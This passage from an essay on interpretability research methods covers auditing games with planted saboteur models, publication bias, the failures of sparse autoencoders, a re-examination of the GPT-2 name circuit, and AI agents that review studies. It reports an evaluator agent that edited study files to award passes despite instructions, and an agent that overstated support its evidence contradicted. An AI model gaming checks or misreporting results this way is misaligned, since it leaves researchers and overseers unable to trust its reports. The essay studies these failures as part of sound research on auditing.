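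Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran an easier game in which three of five models sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do this about 3% of the time, or 10% if the auditor had known that there were three saboteurs. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts. The human found that evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behavior.

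### What planted answers can and can't test

In an ordinary interpretability study, the person who hopes for a particular answer often decides whether the evidence supports it. In an auditing game, someone else fixes the correct answer beforehand, so an auditor's bias can't make a wrong answer count as correct. The bias might happen to lead the auditor toward the correct answer, but it often leads away from it. Anthropic reports that its agents struggled because they fixated on early hypotheses.

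This protection depends on strict marking. A lenient judge can accept an answer as vague as "the model is sometimes biased", which lets confirmation bias back in. With ten guesses per run, an auditor can also name the planted behavior by luck. Comparing each list of guesses with the 13 behaviors that were not planted in that model would show how often a match occurs by chance.

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while natural faults may be more spread out. The auditors also know there may be something to find. Success also varies with the method of planting. In AuditBench, average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that agents caught a planted bias more often in models that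 talked about it more readily, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

Taylor and colleagues point out that a model deliberately trained to underperform may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident. The success rate in an auditing game is therefore a poor estimate of how many natural faults an audit would find. Games are more useful for comparing tools on the same planted models.

### A two-choice test with decoys

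Most interpretability studies have no planted answer, but a researcher can still give judges a question with a known answer. Suppose a researcher has written explanations for 200 SAE features and wants to know whether each one describes the right feature.

1. A script picks 20 features at random. For each, it draws five held-out texts that activate the feature, from across the activation range, and five that don't.
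2. It adds two explanations in random order. One is real, and the other is a decoy taken from a different feature. For "words for legal penalties", the decoy might be "names of courts".
3. A judge who has not worked on the features sees which texts are active and chooses the explanation that fits better. The judge has to choose even when unsure.
4. The researcher opens the answer key after all 20 choices.

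The format is close to that of the image-choice experiments. The researcher should register the pass mark. A judge who guesses has a 50% chance on each of the 20 features, so all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Of these, 15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700 have at least 15 right answers, so the probability of reaching 15 by guessing is about 2.1%. The probability of getting 14 or more right is 5.8%.

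Twenty features are enough to reject guessing but give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a judge gets 15 right, the 95% interval for the judge's true accuracy runs from about 51% to 91%. A judge who is right 75% of the time in the long run would get at least 15 right in only about 62% of such tests. With 40 features and a pass mark of 27, that judge would pass about 90% of the time, while a judge who guesses would still pass about 2% of the time.

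The 20 choices also have to be independent. Twenty people judging the same feature provide evidence about only one explanation. If three people judge each feature, the researcher can count their majority vote as one choice.

The cues that Chen found would not help the judge here. Both explanations appear with the same texts, so the number of marks or the position of the peak can't show which explanation is real. The wording could still help, for example if the decoys are vaguer. The researcher can check by repeating the test without the texts. If the wording doesn't help, the judge should then be right about 50% of the time.

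Passing a test with easy decoys is almost meaningless. Huang and colleagues also paired explanations with random neurons and calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the two percentages they measured. The real pairs averaged 0.56 and the random ones 0.00, so even badly flawed explanations would easily beat random decoys. An explanation from a similar feature is a harder decoy, and a broader or narrower version of the real explanation is harder still. For the SAE feature that responded to "Hates" in film titles, a broader decoy could be "third-person singular verbs". Researchers should report results for each kind of decoy separately. If judges reject the random decoys but not the broader ones, the explanations have the right subject but may cover too little or too much.

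## Reporting failures and correcting for unpublished ones

A study can use fresh data, hard decoys and blinded judges and still mislead its readers, because they may never hear about similar studies that failed. **Publication bias** is the tendency of researchers to write up and publish positive results more often than negative ones. Suppose ten teams honestly test the same false idea, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. As with ten tests by one researcher, the chance of at least one positive result is about 40%. If only one team gets a positive result, readers can see that it is an exception when all ten publish, but they have no reason to doubt it when that team's careful paper is the only one published.

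### How many positive findings are true

A short calculation shows how far to trust a positive finding. It needs the share of tested ideas that are true (t), the chance that a test detects a true idea (its power, p), and the chance that a false idea passes (a):

share of positive findings that are true = tp / (tp + (1 − t)a)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, with 80% power. The table compares strict analysis with flexible analysis that lets 30% of false ideas pass.

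| | 5% false-positive rate | 30% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True ideas with a positive result | 80 | 80 |
| False ideas with a positive result | 45 | 270 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 64% | 23% |
| Share after each positive finding also passes a strict test on new data | 97% | 83% |

Four ordinary choices produced a rate of 61% in the psychology simulations, so 30% is not extreme. The bottom row shows how much one strict retest can help, even after very flexible exploration.

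The share of positive findings that are true also depends on how many of the ideas were true to begin with. If half of them are true, 73% of positive findings are true even at the 30% rate. In 2005, John Ioannidis used a similar calculation to argue that most published research findings are false. Critics objected that he had assumed the inputs, and one estimate based on medical papers put the share of false findings at about 14%. Nobody knows the right inputs for interpretability, so we can't use the table to work out what share of the field's findings are true.

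Of the positive findings, 64% are true whether or not the negative results are published. But publication bias hides the other 875 results, and readers who see only the 125 positive ones may think that ideas nearly always work, when only one in eight did. They also don't see the failed repeats that could have exposed some of the 45 false findings.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on unpublished results comes from Annie Franco and colleagues' 2014 study of social science experiments. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers in that study never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that strong results in the same study were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the loss therefore happened before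 an editor could reject a paper.

Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Lee reports that 93% of the articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines (competitors that were too easy to beat). Only roughly 16 articles claimed to beat a strong competitor. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. They could not count unpublished attempts directly, but because so many baselines were weak, it is hard to attribute the 93% to how well machine learning performs.

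*Reproducibility* (2025) gives several reasons why negative results go unpublished. Journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, they attract few citations, and funders prefer successes.

No comparable count seems to exist for interpretability. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where they remark that they were surprised to know of only two papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. By then researchers had been publishing improvements to SAEs for more than a year.

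### From the Golden Gate Bridge to the first comparisons

In 2023, two teams showed that SAEs could find interpretable features in small language models, such as one for Arabic text. In May 2024, Anthropic reported features for famous people and countries, among other things, in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers increased the activation of a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model produced text about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these steering experiments as qualitative and reports a follow-up test of steering on social biases.

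The demonstrations were sound evidence that some SAE features are readable and affect what a model writes. They didn't show that SAEs do anything better than a method that takes fewer resources. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled that his team at Google DeepMind worked on SAEs for most of 2024 and learned little in the first half. The team was improving reconstruction scores without knowing whether better scores made SAEs more useful.

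The team then chose a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

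The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental cues. The opposite happened:

- An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. This score, the AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.
- A probe on a single SAE feature could not even fit the training prompts.
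- Probes on about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.
- A linear probe that saw only the SAE's reconstruction lost about 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. An SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes because only the harmless training prompts included questions. The team removed this and similar cues, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues point out that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. They made SAE research a lower priority but did not call SAEs useless.

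### Two larger evaluations

Because one task could have been unusually bad for SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They made the tasks harder in four ways: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test prompts of a different kind from the training prompts.

In the first two conditions, the team used validation data to choose the best probe, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores of the two choices. In the other two, where validation data would be misleading, the team compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions.

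One promising feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French, because it responded to the English words more than to the idea.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier result from Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly beat a baseline on one dataset. Anthropic's SAE probes had used every token of the prompt. When the team did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more information.

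*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. A zero on any of these made the total zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
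| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two bottom rows qualify the finding that SAEs underperform. Using labeled examples to choose the feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels accounted for much of the poor score. Choosing the feature this way did not improve steering, however, and simply counting words detected concepts about as well.

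These three evaluations are less independent than they look. All of them used SAEs from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, though Kantamneni's team repeated its core results on a Llama model. Two members of that team also worked on the DeepMind report. On the other hand, DeepMind had built those SAEs, so its researchers had reason to hope for a better result.

### Replies to the negative results

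Samuel Marks, who led Anthropic's first auditing game, questioned whether the DeepMind experiment tested SAEs at all, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. In that case, he argued, the experiment tested a theory about which classifiers generalize, and the theory was wrong. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and discard the irrelevant ones. The DeepMind team largely accepted the first point, writing that it had become unsure whether an ideal SAE should do better. Nanda answered that the team had changed direction because of several failed tasks and many known faults in SAEs, and that the size of the performance gap was still evidence against SAEs.

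Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave a broader reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They observed that probing and steering both start from a concept someone has already named. An SAE probe is at a disadvantage there, because the SAE's features contain less information than the activations they came from. But SAEs can list concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a linear probe can't do. This is useful when, for example, a researcher wants to know what makes people click on news headlines.

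This distinction fits the results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which tasks had failed, and some of them had worked on the headline study that they cite as a success, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test on new tasks. Marks also described a use between their two categories: removing a known bias from a classifier when no labeled data isolate it. His example was a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well there, which made the example weaker evidence than he had thought.

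In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged the steering result. They labeled SAE features by matching them with the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though below prompting. They tuned the method on one layer and seven sites, then tested it on another layer and more sites, which protects well against overfitting.

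The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE score came from concepts selected because a feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The study shows that AxBench's labels lowered the SAEs' scores, but not that SAEs would match LoRA on the same concepts.

### Where SAE research stands in late 2026

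Researchers still use SAEs, but many now expect less from them. Nanda says they are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than simple methods when the researcher already knows the concept. The 2026 conference version of Peng and colleagues' paper still argues for using SAEs for discovery, but its title no longer advises against using them to act on known concepts. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by agarriga, calls the loss of interest an overcorrection. It argues that many features are readable and that better engineering could fix many of the faults, but admits that SAEs had not helped with agarriga's own research.

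Newer criticism concerns the metrics on which SAEs still do well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near random values. These SAEs scored nearly as high as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four SAE types found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance.

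Some of the restricted SAEs were only partly random. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction. Even so, a score that hardly changes under such restrictions is poor evidence that normal training found the model's own concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses similar controls to test the benchmarks themselves, including SAEs with random or shuffled weights and an artificial SAE that is correct by construction.

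The main open question is whether SAEs are better at discovery than methods that need fewer resources, such as asking a language model to read the data. Someone in the discussion with Marks raised this question in 2025. In the later auditing games with planted behaviors, SAEs helped little overall. To settle the question, researchers need comparisons as large as the ones that produced the negative results.

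### Reporting how many cases failed

Stephen Casper, who had published predictions about Anthropic's May 2024 paper, wrote in *EIS XIII* that it relied on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". He praised the experiments but thought Anthropic was overselling them as progress on safety. Defenders replied that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models at all, and that striking examples attract people to the field.

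Selected examples are a problem for some claims but not others. One example is enough to show that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge exists. But to show that SAEs usually find such features, or that they help with debugging, researchers need a success rate, which they can't calculate from good examples alone.

Anthropic reported a success rate for a later method, circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the features that lead from a prompt to the model's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the mechanism. The researchers judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the prompts were not a random sample, so the rate could be quite different for other people's prompts. Reporting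 it is still far more useful than leaving it out, because readers who see a convincing graph in the paper know that about three others were unsatisfying.

A reader can work out how much a missing failure count matters. Suppose a useful method succeeds on half of the tasks people try, and a useless one appears to succeed on 5%. The table shows how a single reported success should change the odds that the method is useful, assuming the tasks are independent.

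| What happened | What the paper reports | Effect on the odds that the method is useful |
|---|---|---|
| One task tried, one success | The success | Multiplied by 10 |
| Ten tasks tried, at least one success | One success only | Multiplied by 2.5 |
| Ten tasks tried, exactly one success | All ten results | Divided by 32 |

In the second case, a useful method would almost certainly give the researcher something to report, but a useless one would also do so 40% of the time. If a paper doesn't give the number of attempts, readers can repeat the calculation with a few plausible numbers and check whether the claim still holds.

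Averages can also hide failures. Smith and colleagues warn that the usual interpretability score counts every SAE feature equally. An SAE could therefore get an excellent average even if it had thousands of readable features that are rarely active and a few unreadable ones that account for most of the activity. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature is active.

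### Where researchers can report failures

The DeepMind team published its results as a progress update on a forum because it didn't think they suited a paper. This worked well in some respects. Marks and others soon raised detailed objections, the team answered them, and a forum moderator featured the post partly because it reported negative results. But nobody had to review the post before it went up, and it still contains "TODO" notes where links should be. A literature search limited to journals and conferences would miss it. A student who reports the same failure on a forum may not get the readers that a well-known team can count on.

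Some workshops, such as "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invite negative results and give authors reviews and a citable paper. *Reproducibility* recommends more funding for such workshops. Lee cautions that new outlets won't remove the pressure to report successes unless hiring and promotion committees give credit for failures.

Full papers can report failures too, as the two larger evaluations did, but both also offered something else. Kantamneni's team tested SAEs on more than 100 datasets, and AxBench introduced a benchmark and a new method that beat SAEs. A student who found that one SAE failed on one dataset would have a harder time publishing a full paper, although many such reports together would show how often SAEs fail.

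Openness can also make a field look worse than others, so comparing fields by the number of failures they admit can mislead. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that researchers who study the later stages of language-model training have had their own disputed breakthroughs, some blamed on contaminated data, and carried on without declaring a crisis.

Some failures don't warrant a paper. Lee distinguishes between failures of method, sound experiments with null results, and cases that could be either. A positive control helps tell these apart, as it did in Sion's redesigned study.

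The reports also need to be easy to find, now that AI agents search the literature and propose experiments. Chauhan warns that these systems can't retrieve a failure nobody recorded and may confidently suggest the same idea again. Chauhan's estimate that they more than double the existing bias rests on assumed numbers, but the basic problem needs no estimate. An appendix could prevent some of this with a few sentences, as in this invented example:

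> We drew 80 prompts at random before making any graphs. Two colleagues who had not worked on the project judged 18 graphs satisfactory under the rule in Appendix B. The paper describes the three shortest of these, and the appendix lists all 80. We also tried to find a feature for sarcasm in two SAEs and failed, though the same search found features for sentiment in both. A linear probe detected sarcasm with a score of 0.91 on new prompts, so the activations do contain information about sarcasm.

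## Checking a finished study, by hand or with AI agents

Disclosing a study's weaknesses in an appendix helps only if someone checks the study's claims against them. "Interpretability in the Wild", the 2022 paper on the Mary and John sentences, is a good paper to practice on. Wang and colleagues published their code and several results that count against their own explanation, and other teams have since tested the circuit in ways the original team did not.

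### The claim and its authors' own tests

The claim is that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps: it finds the names, drops the repeated one, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues filled their 15 templates with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Each template has two versions, one that mentions the right answer first ("Mary and John") and one that mentions it second ("John and Mary"). They sorted the 26 attention heads into seven groups:

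| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by looking at the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read this information and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
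| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over if someone switches off the Name Movers |

The 87% score measured faithfulness. The second test, completeness, measures whether the circuit and the full model stay similar after the researcher removes the same heads from both. Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, then whole groups, and found small gaps between the circuit and the model. They found large gaps only when they searched for the sets that would make the gap largest.

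The third test, minimality, checks whether every head is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing this one as well would have an effect. All 26 heads passed, meaning that this last removal changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04. Because that threshold is low and the team could choose a different set for each head, the test shows only that every head can make some difference under some condition.

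### Five questions for the paper

**What did they search?** Wang and colleagues searched all 144 heads in several rounds, using path patching, which changes a head's output along one chosen route and leaves the others unchanged. The first round looked for heads that directly affect the answer, the second for heads that affect those, and so on back toward the input. With so many candidates, some weak effects would appear by chance, but the strongest heads stood out in averages over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Choosing among the weaker heads took more judgment. Wang and colleagues say they "arbitrarily" kept the eight backup heads with effects above 2%, but add that the exact choice hardly changes how the circuit behaves. The circuit leaves out the neuron blocks, which stayed switched on in its tests.

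**What did the team fix beforehand?** They fixed the task and the method for generating sentences, but the paper sets no passing scores. It says only that the completeness gap "should be small". It also introduces completeness by pointing to the backup heads, which the team had already found unexpectedly. The tests are useful descriptions of the circuit, but it is hard to say which score would have made the team reject the circuit.

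**Which alternatives did the researchers test?** One was a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and some weaker duplicates. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it was more faithful. It did worse on completeness tests that removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but the search for the worst sets to remove found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The case for 26 heads over 13 therefore rests on the milder completeness tests.

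Another comparison was more informative. S-Inhibition heads could tell the Name Movers to avoid a particular name or a particular position in the sentence. The team patched in activations from sentences where one signal was right and the other was random or reversed. The results roughly followed this formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 if it is right, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 for a random name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, so the model mostly avoids a place in the sentence, which "drop the repeated name" describes only loosely.

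**What did they hold out?** The test sentences came from the same templates as the sentences used for the search. The team also tested the Previous Token and Induction heads on sequences of random tokens, which is a much better check because those sequences don't resemble the original task. The sentences that mention Mary again were also new, but the team ran only the full model on them and left testing the circuit on them for future work.

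**What failed?** Besides the failure in the completeness search, the team found in a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium that some heads with a direct effect on the answer did not attend to the two names. The team reported both results, but the abstract mentions them only as "remaining gaps".

### How the score depends on the measurement

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the individual connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. This version of the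 test matches the original hypothesis best. Other reasonable versions gave lower scores, some below zero.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first and then dividing gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score in their study, as it does in this example.

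Scores also varied widely between sentences, which the average does not show. With the method fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher for sentences that mention John first.

Miller and colleagues don't think either method is always right. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to supply it, while replacing them with averages from similar sentences leaves that information in place. Because the two methods test circuits for different tasks, readers can learn little from a percentage without knowing which method the researcher used.

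### Sentences that should defeat the circuit

If GPT-2 small rules out every repeated name, it should have no answer left when a sentence added to the middle of the prompt, such as "Mary was happy", repeats the other name too. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the circuit on 200 prompts of this type and 200 that mention Mary three times.

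| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still preferred "Mary", though less strongly. The circuit did better than the model, but only because of how the test works. To run the circuit alone, the researcher replaces everything outside it with averages. The circuit includes the Duplicate Token heads only at the second "John", so the test erases the same heads' output at the second "Mary". The circuit therefore receives the information that John was repeated but not that Mary was too, which favors "Mary".

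Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing inputs from the repeated "Mary", and the circuit's advantage disappeared. The new circuits used all 26 of the original heads and added 10 or 20 connections to the original 110. The search started from the old circuit, which makes reuse more likely, but the team also repeated it over all heads and found no important new Name Movers. The heads seem to do similar work in the new sentences, although the simple procedure meant to explain them no longer applies.

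### Different cues for different name orders

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that the model completed correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right answer came first or second, and the wording of the template made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the wording mattered more, so a split found in one model may not exist in another.

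The same Name Mover head, head 9 in layer 9, was active in both groups but received very different signals. When the right answer came second, four heads marked it with a signal that an automatic method labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the labels described more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues call these labels suggestive, because a language model wrote and judged them. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their test for interpretability. The grouping doesn't depend on the labels. It fits both the higher scores Miller's team found for one name order and the low overlap other researchers found between circuits from different samples.

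### The sentences GPT-2 gets wrong

A circuit that explains a model's behavior should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 sentences and found 884 on which GPT-2 small scored the wrong name above the right one. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. It gave the right answer on the other 84.8%, so it could not explain why the model got them wrong.

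An average over all sentences can't reveal this because fewer than 1% of them are errors. The errors may simply be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank on some other tasks, but on these sentences it remained for every circuit they tested.

They then searched for additions to the circuit that would reproduce the errors, and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of the model's 225 errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. They also ran two controls of the kind a reader should hope to see after a search. Random additions of the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, and nudging the circuit toward the wrong name reproduced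 20%.

The additions also showed that the object John gives away can affect which name GPT-2 small chooses, an influence the three-step account leaves out. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. In 107 of them, the right answer returned when the team replaced what the added heads had read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack".

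### Which parts of the claim survive

| Part of the claim | Judgment |
|---|---|
| A few late heads copy the name they attend to | Well supported. The copying test was direct, and the same heads matter in new kinds of sentences. |
| Other heads steer them away from "John" | Well supported, but the object and the name order also affect the steering. |
| The model works by dropping the repeated name | A useful summary of the original sentences. It fails as a general procedure. |
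| The circuit keeps 87% of the performance | True for one way of measuring it. |
| These 26 heads are the whole mechanism | False, as the team's own completeness search suggested. |

The parts that survived had a specific test of what a head does. The weaker parts depend on a single score for the whole circuit, and the circuit's failures in strict hypothesis tests fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues deserve some credit for the later corrections, because they described their method and its failures well enough for others to continue the work.

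This audit took several teams four years. Most papers never get one, partly because rerunning someone else's experiments takes hours that reviewers rarely have.

### An AI agent that reruns the experiments

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to do some of this work. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read a study's plan, report and code, run the code, and answer a list of pass-or-fail questions:

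| Part | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effect is more than trivial, and the researchers justify their choices and report uncertainty |
| Reproducibility | Whether the code runs and computes what the report describes, and whether a fresh session reaches the same results without seeing the report |
| Generalizability | Whether the finding holds for new inputs or another model, and whether the method works on a related task |

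The team tested it on 30 interpretability outputs in February 2026. AI agents had produced 20 of them, 10 by replicating known findings and 10 by investigating open questions. The other 10 were code repositories from papers by human researchers. Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

These figures make the problems look worse than they are. MechEvalAgent checked each output three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time. If an evaluator wrongly failed 5% of items at random in each run, then with eight items and three runs it would find at least one failure in 71% of perfect studies (1 − 0.95²⁴). Some of the real failures were also minor. The reproducibility list penalizes repeated code, and many of the agents' errors were crashes that they fixed a few steps later.

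The rates for single items are more informative. The code did not follow the plan in 23.3% of outputs, and the researchers had not justified important choices in 23.3%, though the two groups may overlap. Only 6.7% relied on a trivial effect. The most common coherence failure was leaving out any measure of uncertainty.

Human reviewers used the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 more that the reviewers had missed. Many of the 51 can be found only by running the code. In one study, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. This made the result look worse, so it was probably carelessness, but the same undisclosed choice could just as easily have made a result look better.

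The 20 failures that only people found show what the agent is likely to miss. For example, in a study of how models process several languages, the report gave a neuron's support as +0.13 for the whole task, but a human reviewer noticed that the number came from a single translation task.

### What changes when the evaluator cannot run code

Bai and colleagues tested whether running the code mattered by comparing the full system with two restricted versions. One evaluator could read the whole repository but not run anything, and another saw only the written report. The full system agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of judgments. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for the restricted versions, mainly because they were too quick to mark items as failed.

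Part of that drop was inevitable, because an evaluator that can't run code has to guess whether it runs, while the human reviewers had tried it. The comparison is good evidence that a written report is not enough to judge reproducibility. It is weaker evidence that a report is not enough to judge coherence, because a careful reader can check much of that by comparing the conclusions with the numbers.

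The human reviews are a weak basis for comparison. All three reviewers were among the paper's authors, and each output had only one reviewer. They also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's reviews above 4.7 out of 5, but they knew the system was their own. Nobody outside the team confirmed that the 51 extra issues were real or important. Since agents produced two-thirds of the outputs, the failure rates don't describe published interpretability research.

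The evaluator can also be biased. In early runs, it sometimes edited the study's files so it could award a pass, despite instructions not to. The team restricted its access and tracked every change. Anyone who uses such a system should give it a copy of the code and compare the copy with the original afterward.

MechEvalAgent's main advantage is speed. Human reviewers needed 2.2 hours per output on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's study and about an hour for a study done by people. It would be sensible to have it rerun the code and trace every number, and to have a person then decide whether the numbers support the claim.

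### AI agents as interpretability researchers

One of the outputs MechEvalAgent checked was an agent's attempt to replicate the Mary and John circuit. The circuit the agent tested had a logit difference of −4.2% of the full model's, meaning that it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. The agent still concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent recalled the published answer from its training data.

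In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that a model can remember published circuits. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent designed its own experiments, using about 14 tool calls per component, and its descriptions matched those written by human researchers fairly well. But when the team asked the same model about the Mary and John circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by number and explained their roles. During the study, it had never mentioned recognizing the task and mostly did not use the original paper's terms.

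To see how much the agent relied on the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy dropped substantially once shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone. Smaller proportions of shuffled values had little effect, either because the agent could still see the pattern or because it filled in the rest from memory.

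Agreement with a published paper is also a poor test of an agent when the paper is wrong. Researchers had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support the label. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A score based on matching the published label would have penalized the agent for questioning it.

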